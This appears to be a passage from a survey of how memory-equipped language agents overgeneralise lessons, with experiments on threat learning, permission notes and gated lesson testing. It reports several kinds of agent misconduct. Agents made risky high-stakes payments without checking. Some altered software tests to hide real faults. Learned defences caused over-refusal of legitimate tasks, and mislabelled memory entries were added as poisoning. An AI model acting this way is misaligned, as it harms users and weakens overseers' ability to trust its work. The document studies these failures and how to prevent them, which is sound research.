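*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) studies a language agent that learns from its own harmful mistakes. After each task, a language model checks the record of the agent's actions for harm. If the model finds any, the system writes a policy that states when it applies, what to check and how to respond. The system later adds relevant policies to the agent's instructions. It does not store harmless tasks, so it cannot learn from those that resemble harmful ones.

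The researchers gave the agent 14 policies, written after 11 harmful episodes on AgentHarm, and tested it on the benchmark's harmless tasks. The agent's refusal rate on these tasks rose from 0% to 5.1%, and its average completion score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. On 250 harmless requests from another benchmark, 40 policies lowered the share it answered from 97.6% to 96.0%.

These drawbacks are small for a system that learns only from harm, and the 5.1% is lower than Membrane's rate on AgentHarm. The comparison is not fair, because Le and colleagues used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and their policies advise the agent instead of blocking a request before it reaches the agent. A capable model may detect that a policy doesn't fit its task.

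When the system continued to learn during the harmless tasks, the score dropped further, to 63.1%. Some of these tasks had a legitimate purpose but involved a suspicious-looking step, such as paying an investigator through an anonymous website. The judge wrongly labelled them harmful, and from those labels the system wrote policies that blocked similar harmless tasks.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related system called HARD in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*. A language model analyses an agent's failures and rewrites both the security policy in the agent's instructions and the rules that block its actions. These failures can include unfinished tasks as well as successful attacks, so the system gets some feedback it can use to correct excessive caution.

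Agents with the versions of HARD completed between 91% and 97% of ordinary tasks when no attack was present, about the same as the undefended agent. Ruan and colleagues also measured how often an agent finished a user's legitimate task when its memory contained hostile material. They let four language models rewrite the defences, and two of the results are shown here.

| Model that rewrote the defences | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Legitimate tasks completed during an attack |
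|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 63.9% | 88.1% | 57.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.9% | 94.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 94.9% | 7.2% |

With defences produced by GPT-5.5, the agent did well on ordinary tasks but almost never finished a legitimate task when hostile material was nearby. Ruan and colleagues describe this defence as overly restrictive, yet more attacks succeeded against it than against the defences produced by GLM-5.2. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would not have noticed a problem.

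The exact attack figures are uncertain because the paper's text and main table disagree. For the version with both kinds of rule, the text gives an attack success rate of 6.7% in this test, while the table gives 13.9%. This discrepancy does not affect the drop from 57.8% to 7.2%.

### Who supplies the near misses

In Membrane's live streams, the researchers had a harmless counterpart ready for every attack, but attacks in real traffic don't come with one. Choi and colleagues leave producing counterparts during use to future work. Their streams therefore show how false refusals change when the guard has more help than a deployed one would get.

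These guards also need correctly labelled examples. In the streams, a second language model judged the guard's decisions without seeing the benchmark's labels. Replacing its judgements with the true labels made little difference on chat requests. But a judge can do much worse when a harmless task includes steps that would normally be harmful, as the suspicious-looking tasks in Le and colleagues' study show.

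Choi and colleagues tested what happens when harmless requests enter the memory labelled as harmful. With wrong entries added at a rate of 20%, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4% when the entries went through the normal learning process, and to 32.1% when someone wrote them directly into the memory. Giving unverified entries a tenth of the usual weight brought the rate back to 10.8%. This precaution could also slow the guard's response to a real attack if nobody has time to verify the new entry.

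At Sangfor, people confirm each threat and language models write the counterparts. This takes staff about two hours per threat. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The exception involved a language with little written material for training models. The models that write Sangfor's examples are weak in such languages, and security staff took over after two failed rounds.

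## How a lesson written to memory becomes too broad

At Sangfor, security staff confirm a threat before the guard learns about it. But in current frameworks, language agents with memory write their own notes, as Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Memory Trap*. After the fraud, the accounts agent would choose what to record and would read its note before later payments. It could write a note that covers too many invoices, or apply a narrow note to invoices it doesn't cover. Researchers have studied both mistakes in language agents, though mainly with ordinary requests and tasks rather than attacks.

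### From an episode to a note

The agent's language model writes its note to a file, and the software around the model adds that file to the next session's prompt. Unless the developers also keep the original conversation, the agent can't check the note against what happened.

Liang and colleagues use three scopes to describe the possible errors. *H* is the history of the episode, *m* is the memory the agent keeps, and π is the agent. The table applies their definitions to an invented note about the fraudulent invoice.

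| Scope | Situations it contains | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| sc(*H*) | Those in which the history justifies the lesson | Invoices with new bank details that nobody has confirmed |
| sc(*m*) | Those that the note covers as written | PDF invoices from new suppliers |
| sc<sub>π</sub>(*m*) | Those in which the agent acts on the note | All invoices from new suppliers |

An agent overgeneralises in writing when its note covers situations that the history doesn't justify:

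$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

The caterer is a new supplier that sends PDFs, so the note covers its invoice, even though the fraud didn't justify a rule that broad. If the agent blocks the caterer, it is following a note that was written too broadly. Suppose a new florist then sends its bill as a web link. The note covers only PDFs, so if the agent blocks the florist as well, it has read the note too broadly. Correcting the note would stop the agent from blocking the caterer, but it might still block the florist.

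The same note would also cause the agent to miss real fraud. A fraudster who poses as a long-standing supplier and sends new bank details is the danger the first episode revealed, but the note doesn't cover old suppliers.

In the simplest case Liang and colleagues give, a note keeps an action but loses the condition for taking it. The accounts agent might shorten "hold the payment if the bank details have changed" to "hold the payment". If 20 of every 1,000 invoices have new bank details, an agent that follows the short note will hold all 1,000 payments instead of just those 20. The short note still works against the original kind of fraud, so the agent could test it on that fraud without noticing that the condition is missing.

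### Notes from users harmed by lenient feedback

One experiment in *The Memory Trap* comes close to threat learning. The researchers wrote ten messages in which a user describes a setback that followed from uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam or a report that someone approved without checking. The user complains that people reassured them when they should have pointed out the errors. Five Claude models read the messages, and each wrote ten notes about the user.

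In a new session with one of these notes loaded, the model reviewed arguments that the user claimed to have written. All 40 arguments were sound. Two language models had confirmed this, using a check that also caught at least 36 of 40 arguments with known fallacies. One of those models, Sonnet 4.6, then sorted the reviews into those that asserted a flaw, those that only raised doubts and those that treated the argument as sound. Only reviews that asserted a flaw counted as false criticism.

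Without a note, no model falsely criticised more than 4% of the arguments. With notes, the rate reached 46% for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5, 61% for Opus 4.7 and 65% for Sonnet 5. It also rose for the fifth model, Sonnet 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, tested separately, rose only slightly.

In one case, a student blamed a bad semester on teachers who had never marked down vague work, and Opus 4.7 wrote itself a note not to round up or skip justification. It later reviewed a sensible business argument for serving both existing and new customers. With notes of this kind, it claimed the argument had a flaw in all ten attempts, compared with none of ten without a note. In the printed examples, it praised the argument for avoiding a false choice when it had no note, but called the same move a straw man when it had one.

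The notes had a much smaller effect on mathematics. All five models gave lower grades to olympiad proofs that human graders had marked correct or almost correct, but the largest average drop was about a fifth of a step on a four-step scale. Reviewers may find it harder to invent an objection to a proof.

The interactions in this experiment were benign, and the harm had happened to the user, not the agent. The experiment still resembles threat learning because an account of past harm made the agent see faults where there were none, much as the fraud might make the accounts agent see fraud in honest invoices.

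The out-of-scope behaviour is also harder to identify here than in the invoice example. Someone who asks for strict criticism probably wants it on later work too, so a harsh review may be what the user asked for, though the request doesn't justify inventing a flaw. Liang and colleagues report the effect of these notes only on good work, so we can't tell whether the models also caught more real fallacies. If they did, the notes may have lowered the threshold for criticism, and some users might accept the extra false alarms. Otherwise, the notes just made the reviews worse.

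About 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, which suggests that much of the broadening happened when the models wrote the notes. But the researchers report no comparison with transcripts of the original conversations for this task, so they can't say how much of the false criticism came from how the models read the notes.

### Notes that spread permission

Notes can also make an agent less careful. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the five Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do list. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user answered with one of six phrases like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note.

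The models wrote 599 notes. A language model compared each note with the user's instruction on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93% of the notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. One of them recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

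The researchers then loaded the notes into simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In one, a user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 asked about the account in all ten runs without a note, but applied the configuration in all ten runs when it had the note from a routine deletion.

A real accounts agent could easily have a note like this alongside one about the fraud. The experiment gave agents one lesson at a time, so it didn't test which note they would follow if the two conflicted.

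An engineer may not find the problem by reading the stored notes. Notes at or below the middle of the breadth scale led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. Some of the narrower notes were probably still too broad, because a typical instruction was only at the second-lowest level. But if wording made most of the difference, the gap should have been much larger. The GPT-5.6 results support the same conclusion. Only 15% of its permission notes contained a standing rule for future sessions, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet its notes still made it act without the necessary checks more often.

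These rates don't estimate how often agents make the mistake in real use. The researchers deliberately chose tasks outside the scope of each note and loaded the note every time, whereas a deployed agent might not retrieve it. They also reminded the agent to keep a note that would help the user in future sessions, which encourages it to write general preferences rather than a record of one event.

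### Lessons from an agent's own failures

The accounts agent learns from its own costly mistake. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested agents that learn in a similar way. The agents attempted simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. They completed ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, adding to their memories as they went. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks.

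The table gives average success after the last round, across three language models and the three kinds of task.

| What the agent keeps in memory | New tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from those records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with fresh guidance written for a task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Before each task, the agent either uses the old records directly or writes guidance from them. It can draw that guidance from successes, or study failures and write avoidance rules that explain what not to do and why. Wang and colleagues call the last approach Anti-Persistence. The name refers to storing written guidance, not to an agent's willingness to keep trying.

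The researchers compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks. Storing it lowered the success rate in all four settings tested. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, for Llama 4 Scout on household chores. On the same chores, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

An invented example in the paper illustrates why storing a lesson can hurt. An agent has to heat an egg, and a record of an earlier failure leads it to write a rule against searching the cupboards for the microwave. The rule is right for this task, because the description of the room already lists a microwave, and that would be enough if the agent discarded the rule afterwards. But if the agent stores the rule and later works in a kitchen where the microwave is inside a cupboard, the rule will send it the wrong way.

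The main comparison doesn't separate avoidance rules from other kinds of guidance. In a further test with Qwen3-Coder-Next, an agent that always learned from failures did worse than one that chose among approaches. Among agents that used a single approach for every task, the one that drew guidance from successes did best.

Lessons from failure might also make an agent give up too soon, though Wang and colleagues found only indirect signs of this. On the science tasks, an agent running Llama 4 Scout called the model an average of 5.25 times per task when it had only records, and completed 20.0% of the tasks. With both records and rules, it averaged 1.15 calls and completed 7.2%. The researchers consider the shorter runs consistent with stopping early but don't claim to know the cause. With only rules, the agent averaged 1.33 calls and still completed 18.9%, so a short run doesn't prove that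 an agent gave up.

Other agents have persisted when they should have changed course. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents that solve long visual puzzles on a screen. When agents tried again after reaching a dead end, 79% of the retries ended in exactly the same dead end. Agents with the full history of the failed attempt returned to the dead end at least as often as those without it. In all 24 written summaries, the agents blamed causes such as a click that hadn't registered, when they had run out of free holes. In 15 of the summaries, they advised resuming the failed attempt.

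A record of a failure is useful only if the agent identifies the cause. An accounts agent that paid a fraudulent invoice and blamed the PDF's poor scan quality would raise false alarms about honest suppliers who send poor scans, and would still pay the next fraudster who sent a clean one.

A mistaken rule may also return after someone deletes it. Suppose the accounts agent blocks the caterer because of an overbroad note, and an engineer removes the note but leaves the record of the blocked payment in memory. When the agent looks through its records for new lessons, it may see a suspicious PDF from a new supplier and write much the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They marked a stored rule as harmful if agents did noticeably worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules that descended from harmful ones were more likely to be harmful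 themselves. But difficult tasks could make both the old and the new rules look harmful, so the pattern doesn't prove that one caused the other.

### What repeated rewriting does to notes

Many memory systems revise their notes after every task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these revisions with puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

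In one experiment, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles without any memory. It then studied the same puzzles with their correct solutions, revising its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds. Both methods used the same information, so the decline must have come from how the model updated its notes.

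If a test uses only puzzles that a model has already solved, the model's score is likely to drop somewhat by chance. A larger test by Zhang and colleagues reduces this problem. They took 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory, with an average accuracy of 58.5%. After ten rounds of revising notes, the model's average accuracy fell to 38.5%, and it failed 13 of the puzzles on every attempt.

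The researchers found that the model's notes often combined lessons from different kinds of task and dropped the conditions that separated them. In the household simulation, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. In the science simulation, the researchers compared notes written for a single task with notes that the agent kept revising over 15 tasks. A language model judged that overgeneralised entries built up about five times as fast in the revised notes.

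The accounts agent's note could drift in the same way. It might start as "phone the supplier before paying into a new account". After a dispute over a delivery charge, the agent could revise it to "check unusual invoices with the supplier", and then, after a late delivery, to "be careful with new suppliers". Each revision is a plausible summary of the previous note and the latest event, but the final note omits the new account, the one detail that would have helped the agent recognise the fraud.

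To find out which part of the process caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only how it could update its memory.

| How the agent updates its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Adds notes with the old ones in view, never edits | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, never edits | 64.0% |
| Adds notes without seeing the old ones, never edits | 70.0% |
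| Keeps the original records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Forbidding edits gained 7 percentage points, and hiding the old notes as well gained another 20. The influence of old notes on new ones therefore seems to have done more harm than rewriting, although the researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step. When the accounts agent writes about a fraud, it would probably do better to work from the record of that fraud than from its existing notes on suspicious invoices.

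Revision can also make notes too narrow. When the agent saw puzzles of only one type, its notes worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. An agent that learned about fraud this way might recognise last month's fake invoice but pay a fake one with a different logo.

More capable models also decline, though they can still do better than they would without memory. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own notes over 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% of the test puzzles without memory, reached 58% at its best and ended at 48%. GPT-5.5 started at 78%, peaked at 80% and fell to 68%. Because these results measure puzzle solving, they don't show how much more often an agent would block harmless requests after revising its notes.

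### Whether transcripts are safer than notes

If agents lose important conditions when they write notes, one remedy is to keep the original transcript. Liang and colleagues tested this by giving agents either their own note or the full conversation from the same coding chore. The agents then faced 100 simulated everyday tasks, and the table shows how often each model took a risky action without asking the user.

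| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Four of the five models were safer with a transcript than with a note, and the fifth, Opus 4.8, was no safer. All five took more risks with a transcript than with no memory.

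The result also depended on the task. When agents handled a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. Transcripts lost this advantage when agents carried out a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either form of memory, and both Opus models did slightly worse with transcripts. Liang and colleagues don't know why. A monthly payment run from an approved list is this kind of task, so transcripts might protect an accounts agent least when it pays many suppliers at once.

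A third experiment found a similar split between models. Agents first repaired ten outdated software tests for correct code that they couldn't change. They then met cases where the test was right and the code was faulty, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The correct response was to leave the failing test alone and report the fault. When Sonnet 5 had its own notes, it changed the tests to hide the fault in 82% of runs, compared with 1% when it had transcripts and 3% when it had no memory. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 78% of runs with notes, 45% with transcripts and 11% without memory.

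Under the three-scope definition, a transcript can't be too broad, because it records the history itself, so any overgeneralisation from it counts as an error in reading. But a transcript doesn't mark which of its details matter. The full record of the fraudulent invoice preserves the evidence for the right rule, but it still fits all 16 rules that the agent might draw from it. The agent has to choose among them each time it reads the record, and may choose the wrong one.

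Only one comparison, Choi and colleagues' test of a guard with memory, involved actual attacks. The guard raised fewer false alarms with original records but caught more attacks with written entries.

Notes sometimes help with ordinary tasks too. Zhang and colleagues compared several note-writing systems with logs of past attempts, and in two of seven comparisons the best notes beat every version of the logs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, an agent that wrote lessons completed 74% of a set of app-based tasks, compared with 70% for the best logs. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, an agent completed 23% of 30 such tasks without written skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Logs also grow as long as an agent is in use, and Zhang and colleagues expect agents will eventually have to condense them.

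Some designers therefore try to keep a lesson's conditions in the note. The instructions in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) require an agent to record when an insight applies and when it doesn't. This could prevent errors when the agent writes the note, but the narrower permission notes still led to unsafe actions. Designers therefore also need to test what an agent does after reading a carefully worded note.

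## Testing a lesson before it is kept

An agent that writes "block urgent PDF invoices" after a fraud could test the lesson before relying on it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). It runs the agent on a set of test cases with and without the lesson, and keeps the lesson only if it helps where it should and does almost no harm elsewhere. The method is for language agents with memory, and most of the experiments used ordinary tasks rather than attacks.

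### What broad lessons did to look-alike cases

In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues had an agent write a free-form lesson after each finished task. They added the lesson to the agent's memory and tested it on four groups of cases: the original task with small changes, other tasks that needed the same behaviour, tasks that resembled the original on the surface but didn't call for the lesson, and tasks the agent had already solved.

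Many lessons helped on tasks that needed the same behaviour but hurt performance on look-alike tasks. Broad lessons with few stated conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on look-alikes and on tasks the agent could already do. Errors built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that improved the original task.

Some memory systems test a new memory on the task it came from and keep it if the score rises. *UpliftMem* (2026) describes one that does this, although a separate model later judges which memories work well together. The lesson "Block urgent PDF invoices" would easily pass the first test because it stops the original fraud.

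Tang and colleagues found that narrowing a harmful lesson often repaired it. They looked at where an otherwise useful lesson had failed and added an explicit condition for when to apply it, which could preserve the benefit while reducing the harm. They retested the lesson on the same cases, so the repair probably looks more successful than it would on new ones.

### Four fields and three tests

FGSE stores each lesson in four fields. The right-hand column shows how the accounts agent might fill them in.

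| Field | Purpose | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | States when the lesson applies | The invoice is a PDF and contains "urgent" |
| Behaviour change | States what the agent should do differently | Block the payment |
| Expected effect | Gives a result that software can check | Frauds go unpaid and genuine invoices get paid |
| Verifier | Scores the outcome from 0 to 1 | The company's record of which past invoices were fraudulent |

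The system applies the lesson temporarily, without saving it, and measures how much it changes the verifier's score *J* on each test case *x*:

$$\Delta(x) = J(\text{with the lesson}, x) - J(\text{without it}, x)$$

By default there are 40 test cases. Eight are target cases, which match the precondition but differ from the original episode. Sixteen are falsification cases, chosen to expose overgeneralisation, such as situations just outside the precondition. The last 16 are regression cases, tasks from the archive that the agent already solves. If *T*, *F* and *R* are these three sets, the statistics are

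$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\Delta(x)$$

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F}\mathbb{1}\left[\Delta(x) < 0 \text{ or the expected effect is absent}\right]$$

$$\hat{D}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R}\max(0, -\Delta(x))$$

*Ĝ* is the average gain on target cases. *P̂*<sub>fail</sub> is the share of falsification cases that go wrong, and *D̂*<sub>reg</sub> is the average loss on solved tasks, ignoring any improvements. With the default settings, the system commits a lesson to memory only if

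$$\hat{G} \geq 0.03, \quad \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} \leq 0.05 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{D}_{\text{reg}} \leq 0.01$$

One failure in 16 falsification cases is 6.25%, so the 5% limit actually allows none.

Separate limits prevent a large gain from hiding a smaller harm. By contrast, *MIRA* (2026), which covers agents that diagnose medical images, accepts a memory update if a single validation score rises by any amount. One accepted update raised the score from 1.3813 to 1.3844. Under a rule like this, an accounts agent could keep a lesson that stops three frauds but also blocks two honest suppliers.

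If a lesson helps on the target cases but fails another test, the system checks whether a more precise precondition could separate the failures from the successes. If so, it rewrites the precondition once and repeats the tests with new cases. It rejects any lesson that fails again.

### The invoice lesson at the gate

The numbers in this example are invented. The target cases are eight frauds that arrived as urgent PDFs. The falsification cases are 16 genuine invoices that resemble the frauds, including six urgent PDFs the agent has paid. The regression cases are 16 other invoices from its archive, including one urgent PDF.

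| Test | Correct without the lesson | Correct with the lesson | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target cases | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | gain of 62.5% | at least 3% |
| Falsification cases | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 37.5% failures | at most 5% |
| Regression cases | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 6.25% damage | at most 1% |

The lesson stops every fraud, but fails the other two tests because it also blocks genuine urgent PDF invoices. None of those genuine invoices has new bank details, so the system narrows the precondition to "urgent PDF invoices with new bank details that nobody has confirmed" and draws new cases. Suppose the agent now stops all eight frauds instead of four, and still handles the other 32 cases correctly. The gain is 50% with no failures or damage, so the system commits the lesson.

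The new lesson no longer blocks the electricity firm's urgent bill, but it still mentions PDFs and urgency, which didn't cause the fraud. If a fraudster sends new bank details through a web link in a polite message, the lesson won't apply. The target cases can't reveal this gap because the system picks only cases that match the lesson's precondition.

Tang and colleagues describe a similar repair from their own tests. An agent learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule", but some of those requests asked for a second event or a cancellation. The lesson failed 3 of 16 falsification cases, so the system narrowed it to requests that explicitly ask to change the time of exactly one matching event. The narrowed lesson failed none, but the gain fell from 10.4% to 7.6%.

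### How well the gate worked

The table compares FGSE with the strongest competing method that used the same language model. ACE revises a written playbook from feedback, CER replays past experience, and A-Mem links and reorganises notes. A harmful update is a lesson the system kept that later made the agent worse on held-out tasks. AppWorld is a benchmark of everyday tasks done through apps.

| System | Model | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful updates | AppWorld tasks completed |
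|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 68.2% |
| FGSE | GPT-4o | 5.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 76.6% |
| CER | GPT-4o | 16.8% | 4.7% | 11.5% | 44.3% |
| FGSE | GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 74.4% |
| A-Mem | GPT-4o-mini | 13.2% | 3.8% | 8.7% | 30.4% |

The share of stored lessons that were harmful was about half as large for FGSE as for ACE. The other two risk measures are harder to interpret. Average regression damage was 1.3%, above the 1% limit that every kept lesson had to meet, so the figure can't come only from the kept lessons' gate tests. The average might exceed the limit because Tang and colleagues also compute these measures for rejected lessons.

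Harmful update rates also varied widely by task, from 1.9% on school mathematics to 13.1% on long conversations in a breakdown of 14 benchmarks. Ten of the 14 had rates above the headline 3.6%. AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious text in the output of their tools, had the highest rate of falsification failures, at 19.8%. It is unclear whether the breakdown describes lessons that passed the gate, but if it does, the gate is weakest on the benchmark closest to threat learning.

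In one run, the system committed 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that met the requirement for gain but failed an average of 23% of their falsification cases. A system that checked only for improvement would have stored those 101 lessons too.

The researchers also removed one part at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Version | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful updates | AppWorld tasks completed |
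|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Free-form notes instead of four fields | 16.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 72.9% |
| No target cases | 11.9% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 74.9% |
| No falsification cases | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| No archive of solved tasks | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 76.9% |
| No narrowing | 6.4% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 75.4% |
| Language model as judge instead of verifier | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 74.1% |
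| No monitoring after commitment | 7.4% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 77.2% |

Without falsification cases, harmful updates nearly tripled while task completion fell by only three points. Free-form notes did about as badly, which suggests that tests can do little to control a lesson unless it has an explicit precondition. Narrowing had little effect on harm but saved useful lessons that the gate would otherwise have rejected.

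Every reduced version still completed more AppWorld tasks than ACE, so no single part of the gate accounts for the whole advantage over rival systems.

With a limit of about eight test cases per lesson, targeted selection of cases exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as random selection. Testing still takes many runs. An episode can produce three candidate lessons, which means 120 test cases, each run with and without the lesson.

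### Linking a lesson to its evidence

A lesson that passes every test can still mislead the agent in a situation the tests didn't cover. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* presents WikiTrace, a memory system that lets the agent check a lesson just before using it. Each lesson includes what to do, when it applies and when it doesn't. It also links to a summary of why the original attempt succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of that attempt.

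The agent can see all its lessons when it starts a task. Its instructions are to open the record if a lesson lacks detail, came from a failure or conflicts with another lesson, or if an action fails. Before blocking the caterer, an accounts agent could look up the original fraud and see that the bank details had changed in that case.

The researchers first examined 355 cases in which agents with various kinds of memory failed tasks that the same agent had solved three times without memory. A language model traced 52% of these failures to a stored item the agent had followed. In 70 of those cases the item was wrong, and in 41 the agent applied a sound item to a situation it didn't cover. In the rest, the agent misused an item or failed to use a better one.

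The researchers then tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. One comparison agent had the same lessons without the links. The second row below shows how often an agent failed a task it usually solved without memory.

| | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Failures on previously solved tasks | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

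The 9.7% comes from rerunning the agent without memory, which shows that some failures happen by chance and that even the unlinked lessons prevented more failures than they caused. Adding links helped further. Wrong or out-of-scope lessons accounted for 13 of the examined failures with links and 26 without.

In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that worked. The agent with links to records of past attempts opened a successful one, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. The agent with only the lessons followed the mistaken lesson and failed.

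The paper attributes the improvement to the records, but the agent with links also had instructions to question its lessons. It did better than the other agent even on tasks where it never opened a record, so some of the improvement may come from those instructions. The extra checking raised the cost per task by 17%.

Lessons from failures still carried a higher risk. When memory contained only such lessons, the agent failed 7.1% of previously solved crafting tasks with links and 9.3% without them. For science tasks, the rates were 8.9% and 9.4%. The small improvement on science tasks suggests that access to the record doesn't always help an agent work out why something went wrong.

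WikiTrace never tests, changes or deletes a lesson. It also puts every lesson in the prompt, which would become impractical as the memory grew. FGSE and WikiTrace could complement each other, since FGSE filters lessons before storage and WikiTrace lets the agent question those that remain.

### Removal, expiry and human review

FGSE continues to monitor a lesson after committing it. Each time the agent uses the lesson, the system sets *V* to 1 if the result is bad and 0 otherwise, then updates a violation score *u*:

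$$u_{\text{new}} = \rho\, u_{\text{old}} + (1 - \rho)V$$

The constant ρ determines how slowly old results fade. If ρ is 0.95, three bad results in a row raise the score from zero to about 0.14, which is above the default limit of 0.10, so the agent stops using the lesson. Without this monitoring, the share of uses that went wrong rose from 3.1% to 10.6%. To monitor a lesson that blocks payments this way, the system would need to find out when a blocked invoice was genuine.

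*RefCon* (2026) deletes a lesson if its average usefulness is low after the agent has retrieved it a minimum number of times. The minimum keeps a new lesson from being deleted after one unlucky result, but a bad lesson that the agent rarely retrieves could stay for a long time.

An expiry date removes old lessons without waiting for them to fail. In *Let Them Sleep* (2026), a lesson loses strength at regular intervals, and the system retires it when its strength falls below a set level, so the agent has to learn it again. If a lesson's strength halved every 30 days and the cutoff were 10%, the lesson would be gone after 120 days. That would eventually free the caterer from an overbroad rule, but it would also leave the company exposed to a fraud that recurs every December. The system also deletes the failed episodes once it has drawn a lesson from them, so the agent can't check the evidence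 as it could with WikiTrace.

An expiry timer can also preserve the wrong lessons. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) measures a memory's age from its last successful retrieval, so a vague note about new suppliers might be retrieved every week and never expire, while a precise note about a rare fraud goes unused and expires. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses each memory's type to estimate how soon it will become outdated. With this method, a fraudster's account number could expire long before the rule to confirm new bank details. Its tests concern outdated information rather than learned threats.

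Any of these rules can remove a lesson that the agent still needs. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends that people be able to audit and, where possible, reverse decisions to keep or delete memories. FGSE supports this by archiving removed lessons and recording which cases it used to test each lesson it keeps. A bookkeeper who read the record for "block urgent PDF invoices" might notice that the test cases included no bills from the electricity firm. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes checks on a lesson's format, scope and evidence, but acknowledges that they don't provide full rollback or regression testing.

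### Where testing can fail

FGSE depends on a verifier that can identify a good outcome. In the benchmarks, software can do this by inspecting a database or running a program's tests. When a language model judged the outcomes instead, the share of harmful updates rose from 3.6% to 9.4%. A company can verify old invoices whose outcomes it knows, but may have no reliable answer for recent ones. FGSE also leaves out any case that the verifier can't score consistently, so it could exclude the ambiguous invoices where overgeneralisation is most likely.

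An agent can get a bad lesson even from a task it answered correctly. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a user's software projects with more than 100 stars. The right answer was that there were none, and the agent's answer was accepted. The model that wrote the lesson could see the reference answer, and it advised replying "N/A" if no project qualified. On three related tasks that did have qualifying projects, the agent retrieved this lesson and replied "N/A" in all eight attempts at each.

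The test cases may also miss the real boundary between fraudulent and genuine invoices. FGSE selects most of its falsification cases from situations near or just outside the edge of the lesson's precondition. A genuine urgent PDF invoice fully meets the precondition "urgent PDF invoices", so the system would select it as a falsification case only if the agent had already handled a similar one correctly. The genuine invoice might even become a target case. If the lesson stopped four more frauds among the eight target cases but blocked two genuine invoices among them, the net gain would still be 25%, far above the required 3%.

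Sixteen falsification cases are also too few to establish that a lesson is safe. A lesson that goes wrong on 10% of look-alikes would pass all 16 about 19% of the time. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for chance, but the default gate uses the raw rates. With three candidate lessons and a 5% overall chance of error, split equally among the three tests, the stricter gate would need just over 200 falsification cases with no failures. The guarantee would still hold only for situations like those in the tests.

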